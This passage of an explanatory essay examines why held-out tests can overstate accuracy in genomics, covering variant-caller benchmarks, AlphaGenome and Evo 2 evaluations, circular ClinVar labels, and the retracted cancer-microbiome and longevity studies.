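A variant caller can score above 99% across the whole genome and still miss most of the variants in a particular gene. The standard reference genome mistakenly contains extra copies of some stretches, including parts of the medically important genes CBS, CRYAA and KCNE1. Reads from the real gene then match two places equally well, so their correct position is uncertain. *Curated variation benchmarks for challenging medically relevant autosomal genes* (Wagner, Olson and colleagues, 2022) found that masking the false copies can raise recall from 8% to 100%.

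Li suggests restricting calls to "easy regions" that suit everyone. To find them, he took 151-letter sequences from the reference, about the length of a typical short read, and kept those with no close match elsewhere in the reference and no sign of extra copies in 471 other human genomes. These regions cover 88.2% of the reference and 96.3% of the variants that ClinVar, a public database, lists as causing or probably causing disease. The second figure may be too high, since laboratories mostly add variants that their callers could find.

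Even a perfect list of differences from the reference would miss parts of some people's genomes, because they have sequence that the reference lacks. Hansen and colleagues measured this by applying DeepVariant's long-read calls to the standard reference and comparing the result with HG002's actual genome. The rebuilt genome covered about 93% of the real one, with an error every 5,000 to 10,000 letters. An assembly built directly from long reads in 2024 covered 99.94%, with an error about every 126,000 letters.

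### Recent comparisons between callers

Developers of one of the competing callers ran several of the latest comparisons. Asri and colleagues, some of whom work at Google, report 56,347 errors for their best version of DeepVariant on HG002 and 73,745 for DRAGEN, Illumina's commercial caller. But DeepVariant used reads from a different company's machine, Element's, and those reads gave more accurate results in their tests. On labels for another person, HG001, DeepVariant's lead shrank to between 1.2% and 3.1%, and Element reads no longer helped. The makers of those labels had relied heavily on Illumina reads, which Asri and colleagues suggest may be the reason. The size of the lead therefore depends as much on the reads and the labels as on the callers.

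Clair3's developers compared it with DeepVariant on HG003, using long reads from Oxford Nanopore machines. With about 10 reads per position, F1 for single-letter variants was 96.2% for Clair3 and 94.7% for DeepVariant. Above 20 reads, the two did about equally well. *Leveraging ONT move table values for signal aware variant calling* compares a newer version of Clair3 with three other callers on chromosome 20 of HG003. All four scored above 99% on single-letter variants at 20 or more reads per position. On indels, Clair3 had the best F1 at every depth, but that was only 74.9% at 10 reads per position and 88.7% at 50.

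Companies advertise larger gains. Complete Genomics' press release *New study demonstrates up to 73% reduction in genome analysis errors* (2026) describes DeepVariant models trained on the company's own sequencing data. It gives no error counts and does not name the regions tested, so the 73% figure cannot be compared with the others.

### Seven people and their cell lines

The seven people are a woman of European descent, an Ashkenazi Jewish family of three and a Chinese family of three. A caller could do worse on people of other ancestries without the standard tests revealing it, and Asri and colleagues describe one way this might happen. In HG002, adding the pangenome fixed 9,272 single-letter errors but introduced 5,497 new ones. Some of the new errors were variants that are common in the pangenome but that HG002 does not carry. The researchers expect more errors of this kind in people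 with African ancestors, because large ancestral populations retain more variants, but data from these seven people could not confirm it.

The DNA also comes from cells that laboratories have grown for years, and cultured cells change. HG002's line descends from white blood cells that had already rearranged their antibody genes, so those genes no longer match the ones he inherited. Hansen and colleagues also cite 85 single-letter variants present in only 5% to 30% of the reference DNA. A caller that reported one of these would get a false positive even though the variant is in the sample. These 85 variants hardly affect the score, since there are 4.5 million labels. Differences in sample quality probably matter more. A patient's saliva can contain bacterial DNA, and stored tissue can be badly degraded, but a test on purified DNA from cultured cells includes neither problem.

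### NIST's test of variant curation

Experts build and check reference labels partly by looking at pictures of the reads and deciding whether a call is right. In May 2026 NIST published *Human Genome Variant Curation*, a specification for testing whether AI can do this. The model receives an image of a small region and a text list of the variants supposedly in it, and answers whether all of them are correct or some are wrong. The test has 10,000 images, all from difficult regions. The labels come from a highly accurate assembly based on several sequencing technologies, and experts confirm them.

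The score is a cost, so lower is better:

C = (P_miss + P_false alarm)/2

P_miss is how often the model accepts a list that contains an error, and P_false alarm is how often it rejects a list with no errors. A model that accepts 30% of the faulty lists and rejects 10% of the correct ones has a cost of 0.2. Accepting every list has a cost of 0.5, the same as guessing, no matter how few of the lists are faulty.

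NIST keeps the images secret so that developers cannot train on them. This protects the answers less well than the images themselves. If the images show HG002, whose genome assembly is public, a model may have been trained on his sequence, though probably not in the form of these images.

Testing was due to begin in August 2026, and NIST promises to publish every result. In July, its page for the wider testing programme, *AITE Overview*, listed only an "Example Model 1" and gave no scores. NIST warns in its *FAQs* against expecting similar performance on new data or tasks.

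## Can held-out tests show that an AI predicts what a variant does?

Held-out tests can show that a model predicts the results of a particular kind of experiment, and the best models now do that well for several kinds. Predictions of whether a variant causes disease are harder to test, because some of the labels are based on older prediction tools. A model can also predict a gene's usual activity accurately but fail to predict how that activity differs between two people.

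### Scoring a variant

AlphaGenome and Evo 2, another well-known DNA model, both score a variant by comparing their outputs with and without the change.

To score a variant's effect on a gene with AlphaGenome, researchers compare how much RNA (the working copy that a cell makes of a gene) the model predicts with and without the variant. The score is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, so a fall from 80 units to 40 gives a score of −1. Other effects need other comparisons. In splicing, a cell cuts some stretches out of an RNA copy and joins the rest before using it. The splicing score is based on the largest predicted change at any place where the cell might cut or join.

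Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, is a DNA language model. It learned from genomes across all domains of life by predicting each letter from the ones before it. Multiplying those predictions along a sequence gives the probability p of the whole sequence, and the variant's score is

score = ln p(changed sequence) − ln p(unchanged sequence)

If the changed sequence is a twentieth as probable as the original, the score is ln(1/20), or about −3. Evolution tends to remove harmful changes, so a change that makes a sequence look less like surviving DNA is more likely to be harmful. This method needs no labelled variants. But a researcher can't tell from a single score which tissue the variant affects or whether it raises or lowers a gene's activity.

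### AlphaGenome's two sets of tests

AlphaGenome's developers published two sets of tests in January 2026, and they used a different version of the model for each.

In the first set of tests reported in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, the model was trained on three quarters of the reference genome and then had to predict laboratory measurements along DNA from the remaining quarter. This was repeated with each quarter held out in turn. The model beat the best outside model on 22 of 24 tasks.

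The second set tested variants, and AlphaGenome matched or beat the best outside model on 25 of 26 tasks. The model tested was a "student" trained to imitate "teacher" models that had trained on the entire reference genome, so it had learned indirectly from the regions around the test variants. As with pretraining on the public reference genome, that isn't necessarily leakage, but it means these results can't support a claim about variants in unfamiliar DNA. The first set can't support one either, because it didn't test variants.

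Both counts rank AlphaGenome against other models, so a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. On ClinVar variants that might disrupt splicing far from the usual cutting sites, AlphaGenome had an AUPRC of 0.66 and the next-best model had 0.64. Its one loss was on a laboratory test of splicing, where it scored 0.51 and the specialist program Pangolin scored 0.54.

The results on eQTLs (expression quantitative trait loci) are more informative about accuracy. An eQTL is a variant whose carriers tend to make more or less RNA from a particular gene. AlphaGenome distinguished variants that raise expression from those that lower it with an AUROC of 0.80, up from 0.75 for the earlier model Borzoi. Across 17,675 eQTLs, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the measured effects. When the developers ignored direction and compared only sizes, the correlation fell to 0.10. So most of the 0.50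 came from predicting the direction correctly, and the scores were a poor guide to which effects were large.

AlphaGenome predicted the direction of an eQTL's effect more accurately when it predicted a strong effect. With a cutoff on predicted effect size that made 90% of the predicted directions correct, AlphaGenome covered 41% of the eQTLs and Borzoi covered 19%. A researcher who needs only a few reliable predictions will find AlphaGenome much more useful than its average accuracy suggests.

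The eQTL labels are sometimes wrong because people inherit neighbouring variants together. Carriers of a variant that changes a gene's activity usually also carry several nearby variants that don't, and the statistical methods that estimate which one is responsible can pick the wrong one.

### Evo 2 and the ClinVar database

The highest published scores tend to come from tests on ClinVar, the public database of variants. In *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions*, Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of AI models) and the Mayo Clinic trained a small classifier on Evo 2's internal representation of each variant to separate harmful variants from harmless ones. The classifier's AUROC was 0.997 on 839,000 single-letter variants and 0.991 on small insertions and deletions, a type it had not trained on.

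Evo 2 itself was not trained on human variants, which rules out one source of leakage. But the classifier learned from ClinVar's labels, so any pattern in how those labels were assigned could raise its test score.

A program can easily exploit one such pattern, the type of variant. Suppose 80% of the harmful variants in a test set cut a protein short, and the other 20% swap one of its building blocks for another (missense variants). Among the harmless ones, 1% cut a protein short, 19% are missense and 80% leave the protein unchanged. A program that ranked variants using only these three categories would have an AUROC of about 0.975. Scores within each category are therefore better evidence than the overall score, and Goodfire reports that its classifier also beat existing methods across variant types.

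A model with an excellent AUROC can still give a doctor a long list of harmless variants. If a cutoff wrongly flagged one harmless variant in a thousand, it would flag about 5,000 of a person's 5 million or so single-letter variants. Laboratories shorten the list by first removing variants common in the population, since a common variant rarely causes a severe childhood disease.

The test also leaves out the variants for which people most need a prediction. Of the roughly 4.2 million variants in ClinVar, about 2 million are labeled "uncertain significance", meaning nobody knows whether they cause disease. Researchers can only score a model on the rest. Restricting tests of variant callers to confident regions causes the same problem, because the cases with trustworthy labels tend to be easier.

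### When the same variants or genes appear twice

*The evaluation of tools used to predict the impact of missense variants is hindered by two types of circularity* (Grimm and colleagues, 2015) describes two ways tests on such databases go wrong.

In the first, the same variants appear in the training and test data. This is ordinary leakage, but it is hard to spot because databases copy entries from one another and many tools combine the outputs of older tools. A team can remove its own training variants from the test set and still leave in variants that were used to train one of those older tools.

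The second kind remains even when every test variant is new. Geneticists have studied some genes because they cause disease, so most recorded variants in those genes are harmful, while most in other genes are harmless. Suppose a dataset has 20 variants from each of ten genes. In five of the genes 18 variants are harmful, and in the other five only 2 are. A tool that gives the majority answer for each gene is right 90% of the time. But it gives every variant in a gene the same answer, so it can't help a doctor who already suspects a particular gene and wants to know whether a patient's variant has broken it.

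Grimm and colleagues found that a majority vote of this kind did well on widely used benchmarks. Holding out whole genes removes the shortcut, except that a model can still learn from related genes. Scoring the model separately within each gene is another remedy, and it comes closer to the doctor's question.

### Clinical labels that depend on older predictions

Splitting by gene doesn't help if the labels come partly from prediction tools, as many in ClinVar do. Many of the laboratories that submit classifications to ClinVar follow guidelines published in 2015 by the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics and the Association for Molecular Pathology. Under these guidelines, an expert combines evidence about whether the variant is inherited along with the disease in families, how common it is, what experiments found, and what computer programs predict.

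Under the 2015 rules, a program's prediction counted as the weakest grade of evidence. In 2022, Pejaver and colleagues calibrated several programs against known variants and concluded that the most extreme scores from some of them deserved a "strong" grade. Giving predictions this much weight is reasonable for diagnosis, where the aim is to use all available evidence, but it makes the labels less useful for testing. In borderline cases, a new model gets credit for agreeing with the old programs even where they were wrong.

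Experts also treat a variant being common as evidence that it is harmless, so a model that takes frequency as an input can partly reconstruct the label. Evo 2 avoids this because it was not trained on how common human variants are, but like many of the older programs, it learns which positions evolution has preserved. A cleaner test would use only variants that experts could classify from family data and experiments alone, but there are far fewer of those.

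### Measuring thousands of mutations

Deep mutational scanning provides labels that don't depend on clinicians' judgments or earlier prediction programs. A laboratory makes thousands of versions of a gene, each with one change, and puts them into cells that need the gene to grow. It counts the versions by sequencing at the start and again some days later. If one version's share falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 8,000 while the unchanged gene's share stays the same, that change has probably damaged the protein.

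ProteinGym, a benchmark that Notin and colleagues introduced in 2023, includes more than 200 of these experiments. It measures how closely a model's ranking of the mutations matches the measured ranking, from 0 for no relation to 1 for the same order. Because it compares mutations only within each experiment, a model can't raise its score by recognising a disease gene. For the same reason, the most informative part of Goodfire's work may be its finding that the classifier's scores carry over to scans of the genes BRCA1, BRCA2, TP53 and LDLR.

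These experiments also have limits. A variant that doesn't affect how one kind of cell grows in a dish may still do harm in the brain. Many scans use a copy of the gene that lacks the stretches splicing normally removes, so they can't detect damage to splicing. A variant's rank also doesn't show how much damage it takes to make a person ill.

Other large experiments cover splicing and gene activity, and *BEND 2.0* (Bjerregaard, Antoniadis and colleagues, 2026) used several of them to compare DNA models. One experiment measured how 590,104 mutations in 466 genes change splicing. AlphaGenome's own predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.62 with the results within each gene, while SpliceAI, a specialist program from 2019, reached 0.67. Repeat measurements agreed with each other at 0.81. AlphaGenome had narrowly beaten SpliceAI on the splicing experiment in the AlphaGenome developers'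 paper, so which model does better can depend on the dataset.

Evo 2 did far worse at predicting how mutations change gene activity. In short stretches of DNA that control genes, it could predict the original letter 55% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. But its likelihood scores had a correlation of only 0.045 with the measured effects of 170,292 mutations. Part of the reason may be that the experiment recorded increases and decreases in activity as opposites, while natural selection can remove both. The result is strong evidence that the likelihood doesn't predict whether a mutation will raise or lower a gene's activity, and weaker evidence that it fails to identify harmful mutations.

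Bjerregaard and colleagues also found that a model called NTv3 predicted the combined effect of two mutations with a correlation of 0.50, but predicted their interaction with a correlation of only 0.046. The interaction is the amount by which the pair's effect differs from the sum of the two separate effects. Most of a pair's effect is that sum, so a model can ignore interactions and still score well. The measurements here are also very noisy, with a correlation of only 0.17 between repeats.

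### Blind challenges

A team that tests its own model on published data can try several scoring methods and report the one that makes the model look best. The Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation (CAGI) prevents this. Its organizers obtain unpublished results, give participants only the variants, and collect predictions before releasing the results. Independent assessors then score the predictions.

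A 2024 review of CAGI's first five rounds covers 50 challenges. The methods did best on variants that cause disease outright and had improved at estimating how missense variants affect proteins. The results for variants that control gene activity were less conclusive. Each challenge depends on unpublished data that a laboratory is willing to hold back, so CAGI can't cover the genome evenly. A challenge also can't be reused as a blind test once its answers are released.

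AlphaGenome's result on a CAGI dataset is an example of that last limit. The dataset comes from the fifth round, whose answers were public years before the model existed, so the test is useful but not blind. The developers report a correlation of 0.57 between the measured effects and AlphaGenome's predictions for the matching cell type, about the same as the best rival models. The correlation rose to 0.65 when they fitted a regression that combined many of the model's outputs.

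### One gene in many people

Held-out tests of DNA models usually compare different genes with one another. In 2023, two groups instead tested the models by comparing the same gene across people, and the models did badly.

Suppose people make about 1,000 units of RNA from gene A and about 10 from gene B. Anna makes 900 units from gene A, and Ben makes 1,100. A model that predicts 1,100 for Anna and 900 for Ben has the difference between them backwards, but it still predicts far more RNA from gene A than from gene B in both people. Across thousands of genes, its predictions could correlate almost perfectly with the measurements in either person.

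Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models*, tested four leading models on the genomes and RNA of 421 people. The models could explain why some genes are more active than others, but explained little of the variation in a gene's activity between people. For a limited set of genes, they detected an effect of people's variants but often got its direction wrong. Sasse, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression from DNA*, found the same problem with direction in data from 839 people.

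The training data are a likely cause of this failure. *A scalable approach to investigating sequence-to-function predictions from personal genomes* points out that these models learned from a single reference genome. They saw thousands of genes that differ from one another in almost every letter, but never two versions of the same gene that differ by a single letter. Holding out chromosomes could not have revealed the failure, because the held-out genes also came in only one version.

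Zhang, Tasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Disease relevance and replicability of deep learning gene expression prediction*, attribute high scores across genes largely to the models' ability to distinguish genes that are on from genes that are off. A model needs little more than that to score well. If half of all genes sit at 0 on a logarithmic scale, and the other half are spread around 5 with a standard deviation of 1, a model that predicts only whether each gene is on or off will have a correlation of 0.96. But disease often involves genes that are on in everyone and somewhat more active in patients, and for such genes this model would predict no difference.

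Some newer models are trained on many people's genomes. *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes* describes one, Variformer, which was trained on hundreds of people's genomes and matching RNA data. It is much better than the earlier models at predicting differences in gene expression between people who were not in its training data, and it usually gets the direction of a variant's effect right. He, Palamuttam and Danko (2025), in *Training deep learning models on personalized genomic sequences improves variant effect prediction*, also found that training on personal genomes helped, and the benefit persisted when they adapted their models to new cell types.

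Testing a model on new people is different from testing it on new genes, however. Bjerregaard and colleagues fitted a simple linear model to the DNA of 729 people at 557 genes. For new people, using their own DNA rather than someone else's raised the correlation by up to 0.062 at genes in the training data. At other genes, the gain was almost zero. The model had probably learned the effects of particular variants at particular genes, much as a polygenic score does, which does not help with a gene or rare variant absent from its training data. A larger network might do better.

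AlphaGenome's developers wrote in January that they had not yet tested it on personal genomes. Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues describe a successor that improves on a different weakness in *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*. The new model takes the type of cell as an input. At a cutoff where 90% of its picks are correct, it finds twice as many of the variants that change gene activity in specific cell types as earlier models do. Like the first version, it trains on the reference genome rather than on many people's genomes.

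### Nine billion predictions and independent checks

In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026) published predictions for all 9 billion possible single-letter changes in the human genome. It has about 27,000 predictions per variant on average (Fortune, 2026), or some 240 trillion in total. A single score combines these predictions with those of AlphaMissense, an earlier model for variants that alter proteins.

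Earlier in the year, Steven Salzberg, a computational biologist at Johns Hopkins University, had objected to claims on this scale. In *AI badly needs a dose of skepticism*, he argues that such claims are practically unfalsifiable, because nobody will spend the time and money to test billions of mutations. He also finds it implausible that anyone could predict how genes behave from DNA alone, since heart cells and neurons contain the same DNA. He complains, too, that no one has independently verified the models' predictions.

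Measuring an AI's accuracy doesn't require testing every variant, which weakens the first objection. By the formula for the margin of error, testing 1,000 randomly chosen variants would measure the share of correct predictions to within about 3 percentage points, whether the catalogue held 9 thousand entries or 9 billion. Most variants do very little, so a sensible sample would include many from each level of predicted effect.

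The objection about cell types identifies a real weakness in AlphaGenome, although it misdescribes the model, which learned from measurements in many cell types and makes separate predictions for each. Bjerregaard and colleagues compared the same mutations in a liver cell line and a blood cell line. AlphaGenome's predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with the measured average effect and 0.40 with the measured difference between the two lines. In another test, they used gene activity to identify which of 51 tissues a profile belonged to. They identified the right tissue 69% of the time with AlphaGenome's predictions and 99% of the time with real measurements from other donors.

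Independent checks now exist as well. *BEND 2.0*, by researchers in Denmark who had no part in building AlphaGenome, came out after Salzberg's essay. Ben Lehner of the Wellcome Sanger Institute told the Science Media Centre that his institute had tested AlphaGenome on more than half a million new experiments, and that it performed very well but was far from perfect. The figures in *BEND 2.0* also fit that description.

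Salzberg's demand applies more strongly to the evidence that accompanied the Atlas. In the main example, researchers at the Broad Institute and elsewhere used the summary score to search for the cause of an unsolved case of rare disease. The score led them to a variant in DNM1, a gene already strongly linked to a severe form of epilepsy. AlphaGenome predicted that the variant creates a false splice site, and experiments confirmed it. This specific prediction was a real success, but Google DeepMind does not say how many other highly ranked variants turned out to be harmless, so the example gives no error rate.

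Another collaborator used the predictions to group rare variants in more than 54,000 people and found 22% more links between non-coding variants and traits such as blood protein levels. This evidence is broader because the blood measurements don't depend on AlphaGenome. It supports the predictions for groups of variants, but a group can show a clear effect even if many of its variants have none.

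Google DeepMind states that AlphaGenome is not validated or approved for clinical use. Scientists interviewed for Bloomberg Opinion's *Even Tech Skeptics Can Cheer AI's Promise in Decoding the Dark Genome* regard it as a filter that can shorten a list of suspected variants but can't confidently identify the causal one. An outside laboratory could test how well it filters by drawing variants at random from each band of the Atlas's scores, measuring their effects in the relevant cells and publishing every result, including the misses.

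## Why can systematic bias pass a held-out test?

Held-out labels usually come from the same laboratories, instruments and software as the training labels, so both sets tend to contain the same mistakes, like the diagnoses the hospital's doctors missed in women. A short calculation shows how much error this can hide.

### A model that learns the bias

Write the label y of an item x as

y = f(x) + b(x) + e

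where f(x) is the truth, b(x) is the systematic bias and e is random noise. The noise averages zero for every x and has variance σ². Let g(x) be the model's prediction. The noise in the held-out labels is unrelated to anything the model learned, so the model's average squared error on them is

E[(y − g)²] = E[(f + b − g)²] + σ²

where E means the average over items. No model can avoid the σ². The rest is excess error, and it is zero when g = f + b, which means that the model has learned the truth plus the bias. This model differs from the truth by b(x) on every item, so its real average squared error is E[b²]. For a perfect model, with g = f, the two figures swap places: its real error is zero, and its excess error on the test is E[b²].

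For example, suppose an instrument reads 2 units too high on half of the samples, and a model can tell from its inputs which half. E[b²] is half of 2², or 2. If the noise has a variance of 1, a model that reproduces the bias has a held-out error of 1, and a model that predicts the true values perfectly has a held-out error of 3. A larger test set of the same kind would only measure these two errors more precisely.

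Suppose the test data come from another source with its own bias b′(x). The biased model's excess error is then E[(b′ − b)²], so testing on the new data reveals the model's bias only to the extent that b′ differs from b.

Suppose a test uses yes-or-no labels, 5% of them are wrong in a pattern that a model can learn, and a model matches 99% of all the labels. If its mismatches are all on wrong labels, it is right about those items and the 95% with correct labels, or 96% in total. If they are all on correct labels, it is right about only 94%. A perfect model would match only the 95% of labels that are correct, so it would score four points lower on the test than this model, which is wrong about at least 4% of the items.

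Errors in the measurements can have the same effect even if every label is right. Let f(x) be the chance that a future patient with measurements x has the disease, and f(x) + b(x) the chance among patients in the researchers' dataset. The bias, b(x), is the part of the link between measurements and disease that exists only because of how researchers collected or processed the data. This happened in two well-known studies even though nobody doubted the labels, which were the type of cancer a patient had in one study and whether a person had lived to 100 in the other.

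### Microbes in 17,625 cancer samples

The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) is a large US collection of sequencing data from tumours, healthy tissue and blood. Its makers wanted to study human genes, but sequencing machines also read the DNA of any microbes in a sample. In 2020, Poore, Kopylova and colleagues searched 17,625 of the samples for microbial DNA and reported that 32 of 33 cancer types had a distinctive mixture of microbes. Most of the models they trained to tell one cancer type from the others were between 95% and 100% accurate. Some worked on blood samples, which suggested a new kind of cancer test.

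Three years later, *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023) traced two separate errors through the analysis. Steven Salzberg, the critic of AlphaGenome, led the work.

Poore and colleagues began with reads that an aligner had failed to place on the human reference genome, and treated them as possibly microbial. But aligners miss many human reads. Gihawi and colleagues found that, on average, between 1.4 and 3.3 million human reads remained in each sample they examined.

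A program called Kraken then compared the leftover reads with nearly 60,000 microbial genomes, looking for exact matches of at least 31 letters. Many of those genomes were unfinished drafts, and some contained stretches of human DNA mislabelled as bacterial. The database did not include the human genome, so Kraken counted human reads that matched these stretches as bacterial. In the bladder cancer samples, Poore and colleagues had found an average of 560,000 reads from *Streptococcus*, while Gihawi and colleagues found 36. In one tumour, they searched for *Streptococcus* using a database without the human genome and got 1,434,287 matches, of which 98% were human DNA. Adding the human genome to the database cut the number to 10,792.

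The other error came from an attempt to remove batch effects, which are differences between samples caused by how, where or when laboratories processed them. Several centres had sequenced the TCGA samples, and Poore and colleagues used a statistical procedure to make their data comparable. The procedure first converts counts to logarithms. Zero has no logarithm, so the software adds a small amount to every count, which gives even a microbe with no reads a value. Later adjustments shift that value by an amount that depends on factors such as the sequencing centre.

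The effect is clearest for *Hepandensovirus*, a virus of shrimp and other crustaceans. Only one of the 17,625 samples had any reads from it, and that sample had two. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 samples of adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland, had the value 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples had a value that low. A single cutoff on the normalised value could therefore find 90% of these cancers, even though the virus was not there. The model for this cancer gave *Hepandensovirus* more weight than any other microbe.

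Gihawi and colleagues tested how well a model could classify tumours from such artificial signals alone. They took 66 kinds of microbe and 12,803 tumours for which every original count was zero, replaced the zeros with the normalised values, and ran Poore and colleagues' own code. The typical model detected 94% of the tumours of its type and correctly rejected 90% of the others. For 14 of the 32 cancer types, the AUROC was at least as high as the published one. The original zeros contained no information about cancer, so the normalisation must have added all the signal the models used.

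### Why the held-out samples agreed

Poore and colleagues had normalised all the samples together before splitting them, so adrenal tumours in the test set had the same artificial value as those in the training set. The model learned from the training tumours that this value indicated an adrenal tumour, and it applied that rule correctly to the test tumours. In the formula, b and b′ were the same.

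The normalisation did not take the cancer types as input, and Gihawi and colleagues say they do not know exactly where it went wrong. One likely explanation is that different sequencing centres handled different cancers. Suppose one centre sequenced nearly all of the adrenal tumours, and the adjustment lowers every value from that centre by 0.01. A virus that is absent from every tumour will then have a slightly lower value in adrenal tumours than in the rest. The size of the difference hardly matters. According to Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer (2023), in *Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure*, Poore and colleagues had dismissed a gap of 0.006 as insignificant, but their type of model can put a cutoff anywhere, including inside a gap that small.

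*Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses* (2023) supports this explanation with a simulation of 200 samples in four batches, divided between two invented diseases that had no effect on the microbes. When both diseases were spread evenly over the batches, the normalisation did no visible harm. When one disease was concentrated in certain batches, the normalised samples separated by disease. But the procedure in the simulation used each sample's disease label, whereas Poore and colleagues had supplied only the type of sample, such as tumour or blood. Leaving out the disease labels makes a false signal less likely but does not rule one out.

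The models' most important features revealed the error. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer found that these included a bacterium that causes disease in coral, one that lives on seaweed, and a virus of grapevines. They also point out that high accuracy meant little for the rarer cancers. Adrenal tumours made up 0.44% of the dataset, so a program that never diagnosed one would be 99.6% accurate. After the strictest removal of suspected contaminants, only five of the 33 models were significantly more accurate than such a program.

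### The reply, the retraction and later data

The original team defended its conclusion in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024). The team compared models trained on the original counts with models trained on the normalised ones, separately within each sequencing centre. The two did equally well and relied on similar microbes. The team also found human DNA in only about 1% of the genomes in its database, and removing every affected microbe did not lower the scores. Finally, the team removed human reads much more thoroughly, cleaned the database and repeated the analysis. The new models could still tell 24 cancer types apart, with an average AUROC of 0.95 for tumours and 0.92 for blood.

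The 1% figure understates how much the contamination can inflate read counts. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* (Ge, Lu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the contamination is mostly human repeats, which occur in very many copies in a person's genome. One such repeat in one bacterial genome can cause hundreds of thousands of human reads to be misidentified as bacterial. When Ge, Lu and colleagues extended the reanalysis to 25 cancer types, they found that half of the earlier counts they compared were at least 56 times too high.

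The comparison within centres is a better argument, because the original counts can't contain anything that the normalisation added. It shows that the data held some other signal of cancer type. But an artificial value shared by a whole centre can't help a model distinguish samples within that centre, so the comparison is weak evidence about the published models, which pooled the centres. It also doesn't establish that the other signal was biological, because each centre received samples from many hospitals. Sepich-Poore and colleagues acknowledge that cancer types were unevenly distributed across both centres and hospitals, but consider the practical effect minimal.

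Gihawi, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Microbial Associations in Human Cancer*, measured how well the hospital alone predicts cancer type. Within single centres, a model given only each sample's collection site had a median AUROC of 0.92. With all the processing details used in the batch correction, the median was 0.975. Microbial reads can plausibly reveal those details, since Dohlman, Arguijo Mendoza and colleagues had found that contaminants in TCGA differ between sequencing centres. An AUROC of 0.95 is therefore not evidence that the new models recognise cancers, although these findings don't prove that they recognise hospitals instead.

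*Nature* retracted the 2020 paper in June 2024, with the agreement of all its authors. The retraction notice, as quoted by Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers, states that expert reviewers had confirmed that some findings were affected and that the corresponding conclusions were no longer supported. By then other papers had cited the study 610 times, and more than a dozen had built on its data. Agreement between their results and the study's was weak evidence that the study was right, because they used data containing the same errors. In *Retraction Note*, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin (2025) report that the team behind one of these papers, which presented a model of cancer survival and drug response, repeated its work with an updated method and could not reproduce the results.

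In their 2025 study, Gihawi and colleagues also analysed 8,908 patients with 22 types of cancer from a British sequencing project, where batch effects were much weaker. Only bowel cancer stood out. When the bowel cancer model identified a tumour as bowel cancer, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 18% for the typical cancer type. The median AUROC was still 0.85, so other types may differ slightly in their microbes, but not enough for diagnosis. Two other collections gave the same result for bowel cancer.

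Ma, Su and colleagues (2026) still see a broader signal. In *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability*, they compared the cleaned datasets from the two sides of the dispute. For about 20 of 24 cancer types, the microbial profile in one dataset was closer to the same cancer's profile in the other dataset than to other cancers' profiles. They conclude that the signatures are biological rather than a product of the processing. That conclusion goes too far, because both datasets start from the same TCGA samples, so any contamination from a hospital would be in both. When checked against clinical records, both datasets were good at detecting human papillomavirus, which causes cervical cancer, but poor at detecting hepatitis B virus in liver cancer.

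### A genetic signature of long life

*Genetic Signatures of Exceptional Longevity in Humans*, published in *Science* by Paola Sebastiani and colleagues in July 2010, compared the DNA of people aged about 100 with that of controls to find variants that were more common in one group. According to Alzforum's *Studying the Oldest Old*, a model using 150 variants identified the long-lived people with 77% accuracy in a separate sample of 254 centenarians and 341 controls. The model seemed to have done well on new people.

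The researchers had used several models of genotyping array, a chip that reads a fixed set of positions rather than the whole genome. Kári Stefánsson, who ran the Icelandic company deCODE Genetics, recognised the two variants with the strongest links to longevity as ones that the Illumina 610-Quad chip was known to misread, according to *Serious flaws revealed in longevity genes study* (2010). He worked out from the published numbers that the team must have used this chip for about 10% of the centenarians. Sebastiani then confirmed that the team had used it for 108 of the 1,055, according to CARP's *Scientists Criticize Study on Genetics of Old Age* (2010).

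A fault affecting 10% of one group can produce a false discovery. Suppose 10% of people carry a variant, whether or not they live long, and the faulty chip reports it in everyone it tests. If researchers test a tenth of the centenarians and none of the controls with that chip, the variant will seem to occur in 19% of centenarians (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 100%) and 10% of controls. With 1,000 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one in 100 million studies.

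The independent sample offered limited protection against such a fault. Its centenarians were new, but its controls were other people from the Illumina database that had supplied the first-stage controls. If the mix of chips differed between centenarians and controls in both stages, the same variants would falsely seem to predict long life in both. It is unclear how much of the 77% came from this. Sebastiani said at the time that the problem should affect only the top two variants, while Stefánsson thought it explained most of the 33 that the paper had reported as replicated.

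The team corrected its data and resubmitted the paper, but after peer review the editors decided that the new results did not meet the journal's standards, according to Alzforum's *Research Brief*. *Science* published the retraction in July 2011. According to the notice, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Sebastiani group retracts genetics of aging study from Science* (2011), errors in the chip and inadequate quality control led to false positive variants.

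Sebastiani, Solovieff and colleagues (2012) republished the work in *PLOS ONE* under the same title. An independent laboratory had retested the top 28 variants by another method, and 99.7% of the results agreed. The new model used 281 variants. It correctly classified 89% of both centenarians and controls in the data used to build it, but only 60% of the long-lived people and 58% of the controls in the independent sample. Its overall accuracy in that sample was about 59%, compared with 57% for labeling everyone a control. The fall from 89% is a sign of overfitting, which held-out tests are good at revealing.

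The model had changed too, so the fall from the original 77% can't all be due to the chip. The researchers also report that the model did better on the very oldest people, recognising 85% of those who died after 105. But only one of the 281 variants, near a gene called APOE that earlier studies had linked to lifespan, met the usual standard of proof for a genetic association. The team's later *Meta-analysis of genetic variants associated with human exceptional longevity* acknowledges that the other 280 could be false positives.

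### Changing the bias between training and test

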